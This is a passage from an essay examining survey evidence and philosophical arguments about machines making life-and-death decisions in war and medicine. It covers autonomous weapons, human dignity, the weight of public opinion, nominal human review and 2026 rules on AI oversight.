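Armies use AI for much more than choosing targets. By 2026, autonomous drones had become an important part of Ukraine's defence against Russia. In a survey that began in January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and the AI's control increased from one use to the next within each group. Respondents rated each use from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The table gives the average ratings for four of the countries.

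| Use of AI | Lethal | UK | Germany | US | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse satellite images to find supply routes | No | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | No | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.36 |
| Identify possible targets for future air strikes | Yes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
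| Suggest attack options during combat | Yes | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.28 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 5.06 |

People in all nine countries were least supportive of AI that kills without a human. Removing the human reduced support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. In Britain, support fell by 0.56 points between an AI that suggests attacks and one that carries them out, but by 0.23 points between one that recommends evacuation routes and one that controls drones to disrupt communications.

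Yet only the British rated this use below the midpoint of the scale. The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4. The British average is so close to 4 that it could be on either side. The averages also exclude people who felt unable to judge, who were almost a quarter of the British sample and a third of the French one.

#### Why the answers look so different from the polls

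The questions Jungherr and colleagues asked differed too much from Ipsos's to show whether people have come to accept autonomous weapons since Ipsos found 61% opposed. Jungherr and colleagues described a *defence* system that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield" and didn't mention civilians. Someone could find it fairly appropriate for a machine to shoot down incoming drones but refuse to let a similar machine pick targets in a village.

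The same respondents also judged general statements about autonomous weapons, and these answers were much closer to the polls. Americans' average agreement was 6.05 out of 7 with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and 5.15 with the statement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. Yet they rated the autonomous defence system, which does what both statements condemn, 4.31 for appropriateness. With averages this high, quite a few people must have agreed with the principle and then accepted an exception. They may not have noticed the conflict, or they may have thought that soldiers attacking a defended position differ from the victims they pictured when judging the general statements.

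#### Who supports military AI

Jungherr and colleagues tested three explanations for why people judge military AI differently. Their judgments might reflect their views of AI in general, their principles about machines that kill, or their views of military force. The researchers combined the six ratings into one score and estimated how much each attitude predicted it, holding the others constant. All the attitudes were measured on seven-point scales, so the figures show how many points support rose or fell with each extra point on an attitude scale.

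| Attitude | Change in support |
|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 |
| AI is dangerous for society | +0.10 |
| The international order works | +0.10 |
| Major powers can be trusted | −0.02 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons are wrong in principle | −0.01 |

Attitudes to AI in general were the strongest predictor of support for military AI. If two people are otherwise alike but one rates AI's benefits two points higher, we would expect that person's support for military AI to be about 0.9 points higher. A two-point difference in attitudes to military force goes with a difference in support of only about 0.3 points. Opinions about jobs, elections and government services may therefore affect support for military AI, though a survey taken at one time can't establish that they do.

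Principled opposition to autonomous weapons hardly predicted the combined score, which isn't surprising, since five of the six uses don't involve a machine killing without a human. When the researchers analysed the autonomous defence system separately, people whose opposition was one standard deviation stronger rated it about 0.17 points lower. A difference of one standard deviation in seeing benefits in AI went with a 0.74-point difference in rating, so even here people's general opinion of AI was the better predictor.

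Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Average support for all six uses ranged from 4.61 in Britain to 5.39 in China.

#### More worried and more supportive

People who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive of its military use, including the autonomous defence system. Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to be less supportive.

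One explanation is a security dilemma, in which countries arm themselves because they fear that others will. If AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, people may not want an enemy to be the only side that has it. Other evidence fits this explanation. In an older survey by Brookings, an American research institute, 30% of respondents wanted AI developed for warfare, but 45% wanted the United States to develop it if adversaries were already doing so. *Beyond Killer Robots* also cites *AI on the Battlefield*, which draws on a survey of 2,500 Americans, as evidence that support for these weapons is linked to what people expect adversaries to do. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were a little more supportive of military AI.

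Alternatively, people who say AI is very risky may partly mean that it is important. They may also expect large benefits and want their own country to use it.

Another possible explanation, which the researchers don't discuss, is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, or to choose the high end of a scale. Such people would score high on AI's risks, confidence in the international order and support for military AI, which would create positive links between all three. The researchers had expected both perceived risk and confidence in the international order to go with less support, but both went with more. The same tendency could hide part of the effect of principled opposition, because people also expressed that opposition by agreeing with statements. Ipsos removed respondents whose identical answers throughout a block of questions looked suspicious, but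 this wouldn't catch a milder tendency to agree.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that a rival army already uses autonomous weapons. They could also word half of the statements about risk so that agreeing means seeing less danger. If fear of rivals explains the link, that news should raise support most among people who think AI is dangerous. If the link comes from a habit of agreeing, it should shrink or disappear with the balanced wording.

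## The claim that death by machine decision violates human dignity

When the two drones in the village story were equally accurate, most people still chose the pilot, and some said that only humans should kill. Philosophers and campaigners defend a similar view with an argument about human dignity, the worth that people have simply because they are people. In 2013 the UN's expert on unlawful killings, Christof Heyns, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, objected that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. The argument usually runs like this:

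1. Killing someone can respect their dignity only if whoever decides to kill them can grasp what a life is worth.
2. A machine can't grasp this.
3. So a machine that decides to kill someone treats that person as an object, which violates their dignity.

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey reviews defences of this claim in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). Peter Asaro supports the demand for understanding by pointing to the laws of war. To decide whether a civilian has become a legitimate target, for example, a soldier must judge how much harm the person's actions would do, whether they would cause it directly, and whether they are meant to help one side. Asaro thinks such rules need interpretation in a way that the rules of chess don't, and that a killing without human judgement is arbitrary. In Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, Bonnie Docherty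 also concludes that fully autonomous weapons would undermine dignity, arguing that an inanimate machine can't comprehend what the loss of a life means.

The idea of treating a person as an object comes from Kant. He thought that things have a price, so an equivalent can replace them, while persons have a dignity that nothing can replace. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer apply this idea to soldiers as well as civilians, since a weapon that selects its own targets reduces both to data points.

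Proponents of the dignity argument want campaigners to put it first. Earlier campaigns won bans on landmines and cluster bombs by stressing that these weapons can't tell a soldier from a civilian. The same complaint about autonomous weapons could stop applying if the technology improves, and it suggests that using them to kill soldiers is acceptable. The dignity argument is meant to avoid both problems.

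### Data, mercy and humiliation

"Dignity" covers more than one complaint here. One is that the machine reduces people to data. In *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots objects to weapons that strike people in response to sensor data. Heyns adds that victims can't appeal to the attacker's humanity for mercy. A soldier may see a frightened enemy and decide not to shoot. Engineers could program a drone to spare anyone who raises their hands, but nobody could persuade it to make an exception.

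The last complaint is that death by machine is humiliating. Dieter Birnbacher, whom Sharkey calls the main critic of the dignity argument, thinks dignity protects a short list of individual rights, including the right not to suffer severe humiliation. He doesn't accept that death by machine is humiliating in itself. He thinks civilians living under threat from unpredictable weapons could suffer enough dread to violate their dignity, as torture does, though remote-controlled missiles could cause the same dread.

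One of these complaints can apply to a killing when the others don't. A guard who taunts a prisoner before shooting him humiliates him, but the guard knows that he is killing a person and might still respond to pleading. An artillery crew that shells a map reference doesn't humiliate anyone, but it gives nobody a chance to plead. An argument for one complaint therefore can't rely on the force of another.

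Heyns also worries about the people on whose behalf a machine kills, because they lose the chance to make a moral decision. Rosert and Sauer similarly fear that a society will lose touch with humanitarian norms if no soldier has to live with having killed. Both worries concern the attacking side, so they would remain even if the victims did not object to a machine making the decision.

### Who has to understand what a life is worth

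A missile doesn't understand the value of life, but most people don't think that every missile strike violates dignity in some special way. Humans who do understand it decide both to fire missiles and to launch autonomous drones. The difference is that the commander lets the drone choose which people to kill, so the dignity argument has to require that a human consider each particular target.

Few weapons meet that standard. A crew shelling a trench may not know who is in it. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus examines three arguments against autonomous weapons, including the one from dignity, and finds that some fail to distinguish these weapons from established ones. Sharkey thinks that autonomous weapons violate dignity, but that other weapons do too. Someone who accepts this could also condemn artillery, or even war in general, but then dignity would not be a special reason to ban autonomous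 weapons.

Human soldiers often fail the test too. They may kill out of hatred or panic, or without thinking about the victim at all. A defender can answer that they at least *could* have understood. This helps with the complaint about mercy, because even a small chance that a soldier will relent matters to the person in his sights. But it does little for the complaint about data, because a soldier who sees only a shape on a screen still reduces the victim to a data point, even if he is capable of understanding. Asaro accepts that a human presence isn't enough. He argues that a badly trained person who has seconds to approve a computer's list of targets may be no better than an automaton, so the human also needs time and information.

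*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* drops the demand for understanding and proposes that a weapon shows basic respect if, and only if, it acts as a responsible combatant would. If such a combatant would hold fire because an enemy seems to be surrendering, the weapon must too. The paper leaves open whether any weapon could meet this standard. The standard has the advantage of being testable, but it won't satisfy anyone who objects that nobody thought about the victim.

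The claim that machines can't grasp the worth of a life is reasonable for a weapon that homes in on radar signals. In 2018, Sharkey doubted that machines would ever have real moral understanding. That was before chatbots could discuss at length why a particular death would matter. These chatbots may understand nothing they write, but if a future machine did understand, this part of the argument would fail. So the argument depends on technology more than Rosert and Sauer suggest. They could instead insist that the decision-maker be human whatever machines can do, but they would then need a reason other than machines' lack of understanding.

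Failing to understand a person's worth is also different from treating that person as an object. An avalanche understands nothing and kills people, but it doesn't violate their dignity, because it can't show respect or disrespect. If a machine is equally mindless, any disrespect must come from the people who sent it. The most defensible version of the argument therefore seems to be that a commander who lets a program choose the victims disrespects them by declining to think about them. *Non-conscious on conscious violence* comes close to this view. It argues that the leading arguments don't show that being killed by something non-conscious must violate dignity, and that the real dispute is about how we express respect for conscious life.

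### Whether the victim would care

Some critics say it makes no difference to the victim who or what made the decision to kill. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who calls the dignity argument "almost bizarre" because soldiers have never owed their enemies a dignified death. The article replies that Scharre misses the point, but agrees that being killed by an AI system is not a fundamentally different way to die.

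Rosert and Sauer answer that a death nobody meaningfully decided on is arbitrary, and that this matters to the person dying. It is hard to show that it matters to someone who never learns what killed them. Rosert and Sauer's point about the society that does the killing is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the victim knows. People can also care in advance about how they might die, as those living near a battlefield presumably do.

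Other critics object that "dignity" has no clear meaning. Sharkey cites Ruth Macklin, who thinks medical ethics could drop the word without losing anything, and Steven Pinker, who calls the idea "squishy". Pop's ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) connects dignity with Aquinas's idea of something good in itself and with Kant's view that it rests on our capacity to act on moral principles. Sharkey reports that Pop, finding no agreed meaning, would rather keep the concept out of the debate.

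Rosert and Sauer reply that the laws of war already rely on vague terms, such as "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering". That is true, but lawyers have worked out guidelines for applying some of the law's vague terms, including guidelines for deciding when a civilian becomes a target. There is no agreed test for whether a weapon violates dignity. Sharkey gives the example of KAIST, a South Korean university whose president promised to avoid research "counter to human dignity", including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. It isn't clear what else he ruled out. Sharkey concludes that dignity works best as one argument among several.

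The hardest objection is that a more accurate machine would spare some people. Suppose that piloted drones would kill 12 civilians by mistake during a campaign and autonomous ones would kill 8. Insisting on pilots would then kill four more people, who have dignity too. A follower of Kant might say that we shouldn't add up lives as if one could replace another. But a pilot who mistakes a farmer for an insurgent and kills him hardly respects his dignity either, because the pilot never considers that he is killing a farmer.

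Sharkey points out that if sensors and software can spot civilians better than people can, commanders can use that information and still decide themselves. This approach removes the conflict between dignity and protecting civilians wherever a human has time to look and a working link to the weapon. It doesn't help when the enemy has jammed the link or the decision has to take a fraction of a second. In those cases, anyone who treats dignity as an absolute bar to machine decisions has to accept the extra deaths or give up the strike.

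### Revulsion as a reason

In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow tries to avoid these disputes by appealing to convention. What counts as respect depends partly on what a society understands by it. People feel disgust at the mutilation of corpses, for example. Societies disagree about what counts as mutilation, but someone who does it where people consider it an outrage does show disrespect. Sparrow thinks that most people feel a similar revulsion at sending a robot to kill. If so, sending one expresses contempt for the victim's life, whatever the robot understands.

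One critic grants the revulsion for the sake of argument and asks how much it should count. He separates basic respect for persons, which may underlie most of our duties, from the symbolic respect we show by following people's customs. Suppose an enemy believes that copper contaminates the soul and begs us to use copper-free bullets. If other bullets work just as well, we have some reason to agree. But if copper bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering, those benefits outweigh that reason. On this view, revulsion at autonomous weapons is a reason not to use them, but a weak one that saving lives could outweigh.

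Sparrow could fairly answer that a convention about who may kill is more central to respect than one about metals. But his argument also requires that people feel the revulsion, and the polls give only indirect evidence that they do. In the later Ipsos poll, most opponents chose the reason that machines should not be allowed to kill, which could reflect revulsion or just a firm opinion. Sparrow also accepts that any revulsion may fade as the weapons become familiar.

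### Few people mention dignity

Rosert and Sauer expect the dignity argument to catch on because the public's reaction to autonomous weapons is "mostly visceral". Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested in *Algorithmic Aversion* whether people who care more about dignity are in fact more opposed. A month after the village experiment, they questioned 836 of its 999 participants again and averaged their answers to three items, each on a six-point scale:

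- whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity
- whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans
- whether a new method of execution would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously.

For the last item, participants imagined that their government was considering an "autonomous execution module" for its prisons. The researchers chose this example because, as with the drone, a machine makes a decision about a human life.

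People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The link remained when the researchers controlled for age, politics, attitudes to robots and approval of drone strikes, but not when they weighted the sample to resemble the population. They suspect the weighting made a difference because younger people were less likely to return for the follow-up.

The link is also less informative than it looks, because someone who agrees with the scale's statement that only humans should kill humans has almost answered the question about the drone, and could agree for reasons unrelated to dignity. The scale's questions came after the choice, so some people may have answered them to be consistent with it.

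Concern about dignity predicted people's choices much less well in the two groups where the piloted drone was more likely than the autonomous one to hit civilians, and the link was no longer statistically significant in either group. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude that many people will set dignity aside to reduce mistakes. That fits the number of participants who chose the autonomous drone once it was safer, but they may also have thought that dignity required sparing civilians, and the two explanations can't be distinguished using the study's scale.

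In the separate survey, 1,037 Americans compared the two drones directly. Of these, 41% considered killing by a computer program less ethical than killing by a human pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. People's views about ethics, but not dignity, predicted which drone they chose.

Most people don't seem to object to autonomous drones on grounds of dignity. When participants in the village experiment explained their choices in their own words, none used the word "dignity" or mentioned treating people as objects. But some made remarks about human compassion that come close to Heyns's complaint about mercy, so they may share part of the philosophers' objection without calling it dignity. If "dignity" makes people think of humiliation instead, they could reasonably see no difference between two missiles that blow someone apart in the same way.

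### Patients who feel like objects

Patients usually survive a machine's decision, so researchers can ask how it would feel to be the person it decides about. In their experiment on diagnosis and allocation, Formosa and colleagues asked 478 North Americans to imagine that they were the patient, not counting 265 others excluded for failing at least two of four attention checks. Besides skin cancer and ventilators, the stories covered an anxiety disorder, an eye disease and a kidney transplant. Each person read two or three of the 20 versions.

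They then rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how far the decision-maker had treated them with dignity and respect, and how far it had dehumanised them, for example by treating them like an object.

| Outcome for the patient | Respect, human | Respect, AI | Dehumanised, human | Dehumanised, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| Not diagnosed | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
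| Got the kidney or ventilator | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Didn't get it | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

People felt more dehumanised by the AI than by a human in every case. They felt more dehumanised even by an AI that gave them the kidney or ventilator than by a human who refused it (scores of 3.31 and 3.01).

The results for respect are less clear. The AI scored significantly lower than the human for diagnosis but not for allocating kidneys and ventilators, and Formosa and colleagues conclude that who decides matters more in diagnosis. But the average gaps are fairly similar, about 0.36 points for diagnosis and 0.22 for allocation. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could easily explain the difference between them (p ≈ 0.3). The same calculation gives much stronger support to the paper's other conclusion, that the outcome affects respect more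 in allocation (p ≈ 0.007).

In their comments on the diagnosis stories, many participants said they felt respected because someone or something had taken their symptoms seriously. One credited the app with respect because it "asked me appropriate questions about my symptoms". Others thought that an AI without feelings could neither respect nor disrespect them, which is the point about the avalanche. In the allocation stories, people complained about becoming a number even when a human had decided, as can happen when a committee uses a points system.

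Formosa and colleagues didn't say how accurate the AI was, so some participants may have rated it low because they expected worse care. The study also doesn't show how real patients feel while they wait for a ventilator.

### Dignity in hospitals and in war

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. In the drone survey, onlookers compared two ways of killing a stranger, whereas in the medical study, people judged how one decision-maker had treated *them*. Asking people how far each drone treats its victim as an object would make the results much more comparable. People might see a difference that they didn't see when asked about "dignity".

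Arguments about dignity also differ between the two domains. Ng (2025), in *Reconsidering Human Dignity in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI doctor with every ethical problem solved except dignity. She argues that it still couldn't uphold a patient's dignity alone, because dignity is realised in a relationship with another person. But she also asks whether this matters if the AI does nothing to undermine dignity and other people can show the patient respect.

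In a hospital, a nurse can often explain an AI's diagnosis, and a doctor can hear an appeal from a patient who didn't get a kidney. Formosa and colleagues suggest having humans review every refusal, though this could cancel out the time the AI saves. A machine may even spare some patients the humiliation of describing their symptoms to a person. Dignity in medicine is therefore mostly a reason to keep people involved in care, and it is compatible with machines making many of the decisions.

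The dignity argument is meant to rule out machine decisions to kill in war. If the victim of a drone strike is owed any consideration, it has to come before the drone fires, because nobody can make up for the lack of it afterwards. Death after a ventilator is switched off is just as final, but doctors usually have time to talk to the family and think about the patient before a machine's decision takes effect.

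## Whether public opinion should decide where machines may be used

Surveys measure whether people accept a use of a machine, not whether the use is right or whether a hospital, company or army is entitled to impose it on people who may object. In the drone survey, most people saw no difference in dignity between the two strikes, and a large majority favored the pilot. Neither result settles whether the philosophers who do see a difference in dignity are right.

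Each claim needs its own support. A survey, or a record of what people choose, can show that they accept a use if it covers the people concerned and describes the use accurately. Showing that the use is right requires reasons that would hold without a poll: whom it helps and harms, how the alternatives compare, and whether it violates anyone's rights. An institution's entitlement to decide, which political philosophers call legitimacy, depends on where its power comes from and how it uses that power, including whether the law gives it this decision, whether the people affected had a say and can challenge the result, and whether anyone is accountable for it.

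Whether a decision is good is a separate question from whether someone had the right to make it. Suppose a hospital secretly lets a program choose treatments, and its patients do better. The treatments may be right, and the patients might have agreed to the program, but the hospital had no right to hide it from them. A parliament, on the other hand, can have every right to pass a law that turns out to be a mistake. When California barred Waymo from its freeways, the regulator's authority came from state law, not from the popularity of driverless taxis.

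### Reasons to listen to the public

The best-known legal argument for listening to the public concerns weapons. It relies on the Martens Clause, which takes its name from a Russian diplomat at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" still protect people whom existing law doesn't cover. Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, apply the clause to autonomous weapons roughly like this:

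1. The clause gives public conscience a role where the law doesn't clearly cover a new weapon.
2. Autonomous weapons are such a case, because they transfer the decision to kill from a human to a machine.
3. Public consultation, including polls, can help to establish what the public conscience demands.
4. So governments should take the results into account when they decide whether to permit these weapons.

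Governments that oppose a treaty reject step 2 because they say existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The problem with step 3 is that a poll records what people think a few seconds after hearing about a matter, whereas their conscience is presumably what they think after considering it. Many Americans in Jungherr's survey condemned autonomous weapons in general and then found one fairly appropriate, so their views don't seem settled. A citizens' jury, in which randomly chosen people question experts for several days before voting, would come closer to what the clause describes. Lawyers also disagree about how much force the clause has, as Millar and Moon acknowledge.

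The need for democratic consent gives the public a say over the use of machines in public hospitals as well as in war. An army kills in its citizens' name and with their taxes, and a public hospital spends their money. Voters can't approve every piece of equipment, so they leave most choices to officials. But letting a machine choose whom to kill, or when to end a patient's treatment, is a large enough change that officials can't plausibly assume voters have already agreed to it.

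There is also a practical reason to consider public opinion, even when it is mistaken. A transplant service, for example, needs donors, so it can't ignore the one in ten people in the British liver survey who might become less willing to donate. But this reasoning gives more influence to people who can withdraw their cooperation, such as organ donors, than to people who can't, such as a man in a coma.

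### Why a majority isn't enough

Public opinion shifts with the wording of the question. Millar and Moon compare asking whether a government should develop autonomous weapons with asking whether it should develop them "to guard against terrorism". People who know nothing about the weapons can still answer the second question, because they have a view about terrorism. Millar and Moon illustrate this by imagining a question about whether a government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism, which people could also answer without knowing what a phased cyclotron is.

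Emotion can add to the problem. Millar and Moon describe an experiment in which some participants watched a bully humiliate and beat up a teenager, and others watched abstract shapes. Those who had seen the bully then wanted harsher punishment for an unrelated person whose carelessness had caused an injury. A question that mentions terrorists might similarly make people angry enough to approve of almost any weapon.

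Their remedy is to ask about what sets the technology apart, such as finding and killing targets without direct human intervention. That suits a debate about a general ban, but is much less useful to a hospital, which has to decide about one use and needs to know what people think of it. Leaving out the context also doesn't make a question neutral, since people may imagine killer robots from films.

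Opinion can also change quickly. Human Rights Watch compared the 2018 Ipsos poll with a nearly identical one from January 2017. In less than two years, opposition to autonomous weapons rose by 24 percentage points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. Some of this may reflect slightly different wording or different samples. Whatever the cause, a government that banned or approved a weapon based on one poll might find that the next poll no longer showed a majority for its decision.

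Public opinion still has value even though it shifts with framing and emotion. Elections shift with them too, and the usual response is more debate rather than fewer elections. An objection that recurs under different wordings of a question deserves more weight than one that appears under a single wording. By that standard, unease about machines that kill without a human deserves attention. People in all nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed found such machines the least acceptable of six military uses, even though the survey described a defensive system.

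False beliefs are easier to deal with, in principle. Americans guessed that an autonomous drone would misidentify people much more often than a piloted one, and many changed their choice when the story gave figures that favoured the machine. An institution can publish the real figures and ask the public again. It can't fairly assume that everyone who still objects has misunderstood, because some objections aren't about how often the machine makes mistakes.

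The most serious problem is that poll respondents are usually not the people at risk. In the village experiment, Americans chose which drone to send to Nigeria, but even a large, well-informed majority of Americans cannot consent on the villagers' behalf. The survey by Jungherr and colleagues didn't include Ukraine or any other country where people were living through a war. Most respondents to hospital surveys are healthy, and they may think differently once they or their parents are on a ventilator.

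Researchers could survey more people who live near the fighting, and more patients' families. But those people may disagree with one another, and a Ukrainian who wants autonomous weapons for defence doesn't speak for a civilian on the other side. Decisions about where machines may be used therefore have to rest partly on rights. The laws of war protect civilians whether or not anyone polls them, and a majority of voters can't remove that protection.

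### Matching the objection to the answer

Objections about error depend on how well the machine performs, so evidence of performance should answer them. That evidence has to come from conditions like those in which the institution will use the machine, and it has to cover the kinds of mistake that people fear. Whether a diagnostic program misses more tumours than doctors do doesn't depend on how many people approve of it.

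The objection that a machine would override a patient's wishes depends on what that patient wants. Accuracy figures can't establish that, and neither can a national survey, because even if nine people in ten were happy for a program to choose their treatment, this patient might be the tenth. The hospital has to ask her or, if she can't answer, find out what she said earlier and talk to people who know her.

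Reasonable people will keep disagreeing about objections of principle, such as that no machine should ever decide to end a human life. There is little need for a vote when each person can choose for themselves. A patient can refuse to have a machine involved in her care without stopping other patients from using one. An army can't offer citizens that choice, because it can't fire an autonomous weapon on behalf of only those who approve. Disagreements of that kind need a public decision, made through a legislature or a treaty after open debate, that can be reversed later.

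A majority can still be wrong about the principle. A fair public decision gives the losing side a reason to go along with the result while it argues for a change. It gives much less reason to people outside the country, who had no vote.

People hold several objections at once, and they may offer the one that sounds most respectable. Someone who complains about errors may also have a moral objection that emerges only after the errors are fixed. An institution that has answered one objection should therefore expect others, and shouldn't treat them as proof of bad faith.

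### When a human approval is only nominal

The usual compromise is for the machine to recommend a decision and a human to approve it. The reviewer may catch mistakes, especially those that depend on facts the machine never received. She can make an exception, hear an appeal and explain the decision to the person it affects. She can also be held responsible for the decision, but only if she really could have decided otherwise.

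Human review doesn't guarantee better decisions, so its effect has to be measured. Suppose a program is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. A reviewer corrects 4 of its mistakes but overrules it in 6 cases where it was right, so the number of errors rises from 10 to 12. Her review might still be worth having if the mistakes she corrects would have killed people and those she introduces can be fixed later.

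A reviewer may also just follow the machine. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with an assistant, a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in an invented war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill about 4 million.

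Each cadet first chose alone. The assistant then advised minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. The robot and human assistants were about equally persuasive (20 of 41 cadets changed their answers with the robot, and 10 of 21 with the human). When the assistant gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answers.

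It is worrying that advice containing no new facts changed so many cadets' answers to a question about millions of deaths. But the dilemma was hypothetical, and no group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because someone kept asking. The experiment still casts doubt on the popular safeguard of having people record a judgement before seeing the machine's. The cadets did this, and about half still changed their answers after the first advice. Recording the first judgement at least lets an institution see how often people change their answers after seeing the machine's.

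Jungherr and colleagues argue that a human who is formally "in the loop" must also be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong and take responsibility for the outcome. An approval is therefore nominal if the reviewer has ten seconds for each case, sees only the machine's conclusion, or risks her career by disagreeing.

A very low rate of disagreement with the machine is a warning sign that a reviewer isn't checking its recommendations, but it isn't proof, because the machine may be right. An institution can find out by adding a few test cases, with no real patient or target attached, in which the recommendation is plainly wrong, and seeing whether the reviewer approves them.

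Courts have begun to consider how much a decision relies on a machine, not only whether a person formally approved it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Millar and Moon think the public should help define "meaningful human control", the phrase diplomats use for oversight of weapons. The public can reasonably say what control is for, such as mercy, accuracy or having someone to blame. But a poll can't determine whether ten seconds is long enough to spot a school in a drone's video, because that is a factual question.

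### A hospital considers a model for life support

A hypothetical hospital treats about a hundred comatose patients a year. A company offers it a model that predicts whether each patient will regain consciousness. The hospital could let the model recommend withdrawing life support and leave the decision to a doctor, or it could let the model decide.

Error should be considered first, and the company's accuracy figure may be badly misleading. Suppose that in past data the model predicted that 100 patients would never wake up. Doctors withdrew life support from 80 of them, who died. Of the 20 who stayed on it, 2 woke up. The records appear to show 2 mistakes in 100, but no one can know whether any of the 80 would have woken up if they had stayed on life support. Among the 20 who did, the model was wrong about 2, or 10%.

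The true figure may be lower, since doctors probably continued treatment for the patients who seemed most likely to recover, but the hospital can't tell from these records. It would learn more from places where doctors rarely withdraw treatment, and from running the model for a year with its predictions hidden from staff so that they can't influence care. It also needs a separate count of the patients whom the model wrongly predicted would never wake.

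Even with a perfect prognosis, the hospital wouldn't know what the patient wants. One man might want to stay on a ventilator as long as there is any chance, and another might refuse it even with good odds of waking up, if he would be severely disabled. Before planned operations, the hospital could ask patients what treatment they would want and what part a program may play in the decision. For those who arrive unconscious, it would have to ask the family. If the family objects to the model, doctors can decide without it, as they do now, and little is lost. A patient with no family and no written wishes has nobody to object for him, so he needs more protection from the model than other patients, perhaps an independent advocate.

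Allowing people to opt out answers most objections of principle to a model that only recommends, but not the objection that no patient should die by a machine's decision. A hospital board has no standing to settle that dispute for everyone, even with a favourable survey of local residents. In most places, letting the model decide would require a change in the law, after a public argument.

The hospital could defend using the model's recommendations if the doctor still judged each case for herself. Before seeing the prediction, she would examine the patient and write down her own prognosis. She would know what information the model had and hadn't used, talk to the family, and be free to reject the recommendation without having to justify herself to a manager. If her prognosis differed from the model's, she would normally wait and test again. The hospital would also have to tell families that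 it uses the model. People approved less of switching off a patient's ventilator when an AI had recommended it, even when a human made the decision, so managers may be tempted to keep quiet. That would make matters worse, because families can't object to a model they don't know about.

The case for letting the model decide is weak even if it is very accurate. Withdrawal is rarely urgent, so a human has time to consider it, and the hospital would gain only some of the doctor's time. The best counterargument is that the doctor may make the results worse, like the reviewer who turned 10 errors into 12. If the silent trial showed this, the hospital would have a good reason to change how doctors review the predictions, for instance by requiring a second opinion before anyone overrules the model to *withdraw* treatment. But this result wouldn't show that the hospital was entitled to remove doctors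 from the decision.

### The rules in December 2026

Some of these conditions will become legal duties under the European Union's AI Act. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, so it would probably apply to the hospital's model if it counts as a medical device. Until then, a hospital can meet the conditions voluntarily.

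The Act doesn't apply to military systems. In the United States, a Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 governs autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them. It calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive doesn't require a human to approve each target.

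American policy in 2026 has mostly favoured speed. In June, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months after his proposal, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for settling the plan's details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

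Some members of Congress want firmer limits. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such rules must also pass both houses of Congress to become law.

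#### A supplier's right to refuse

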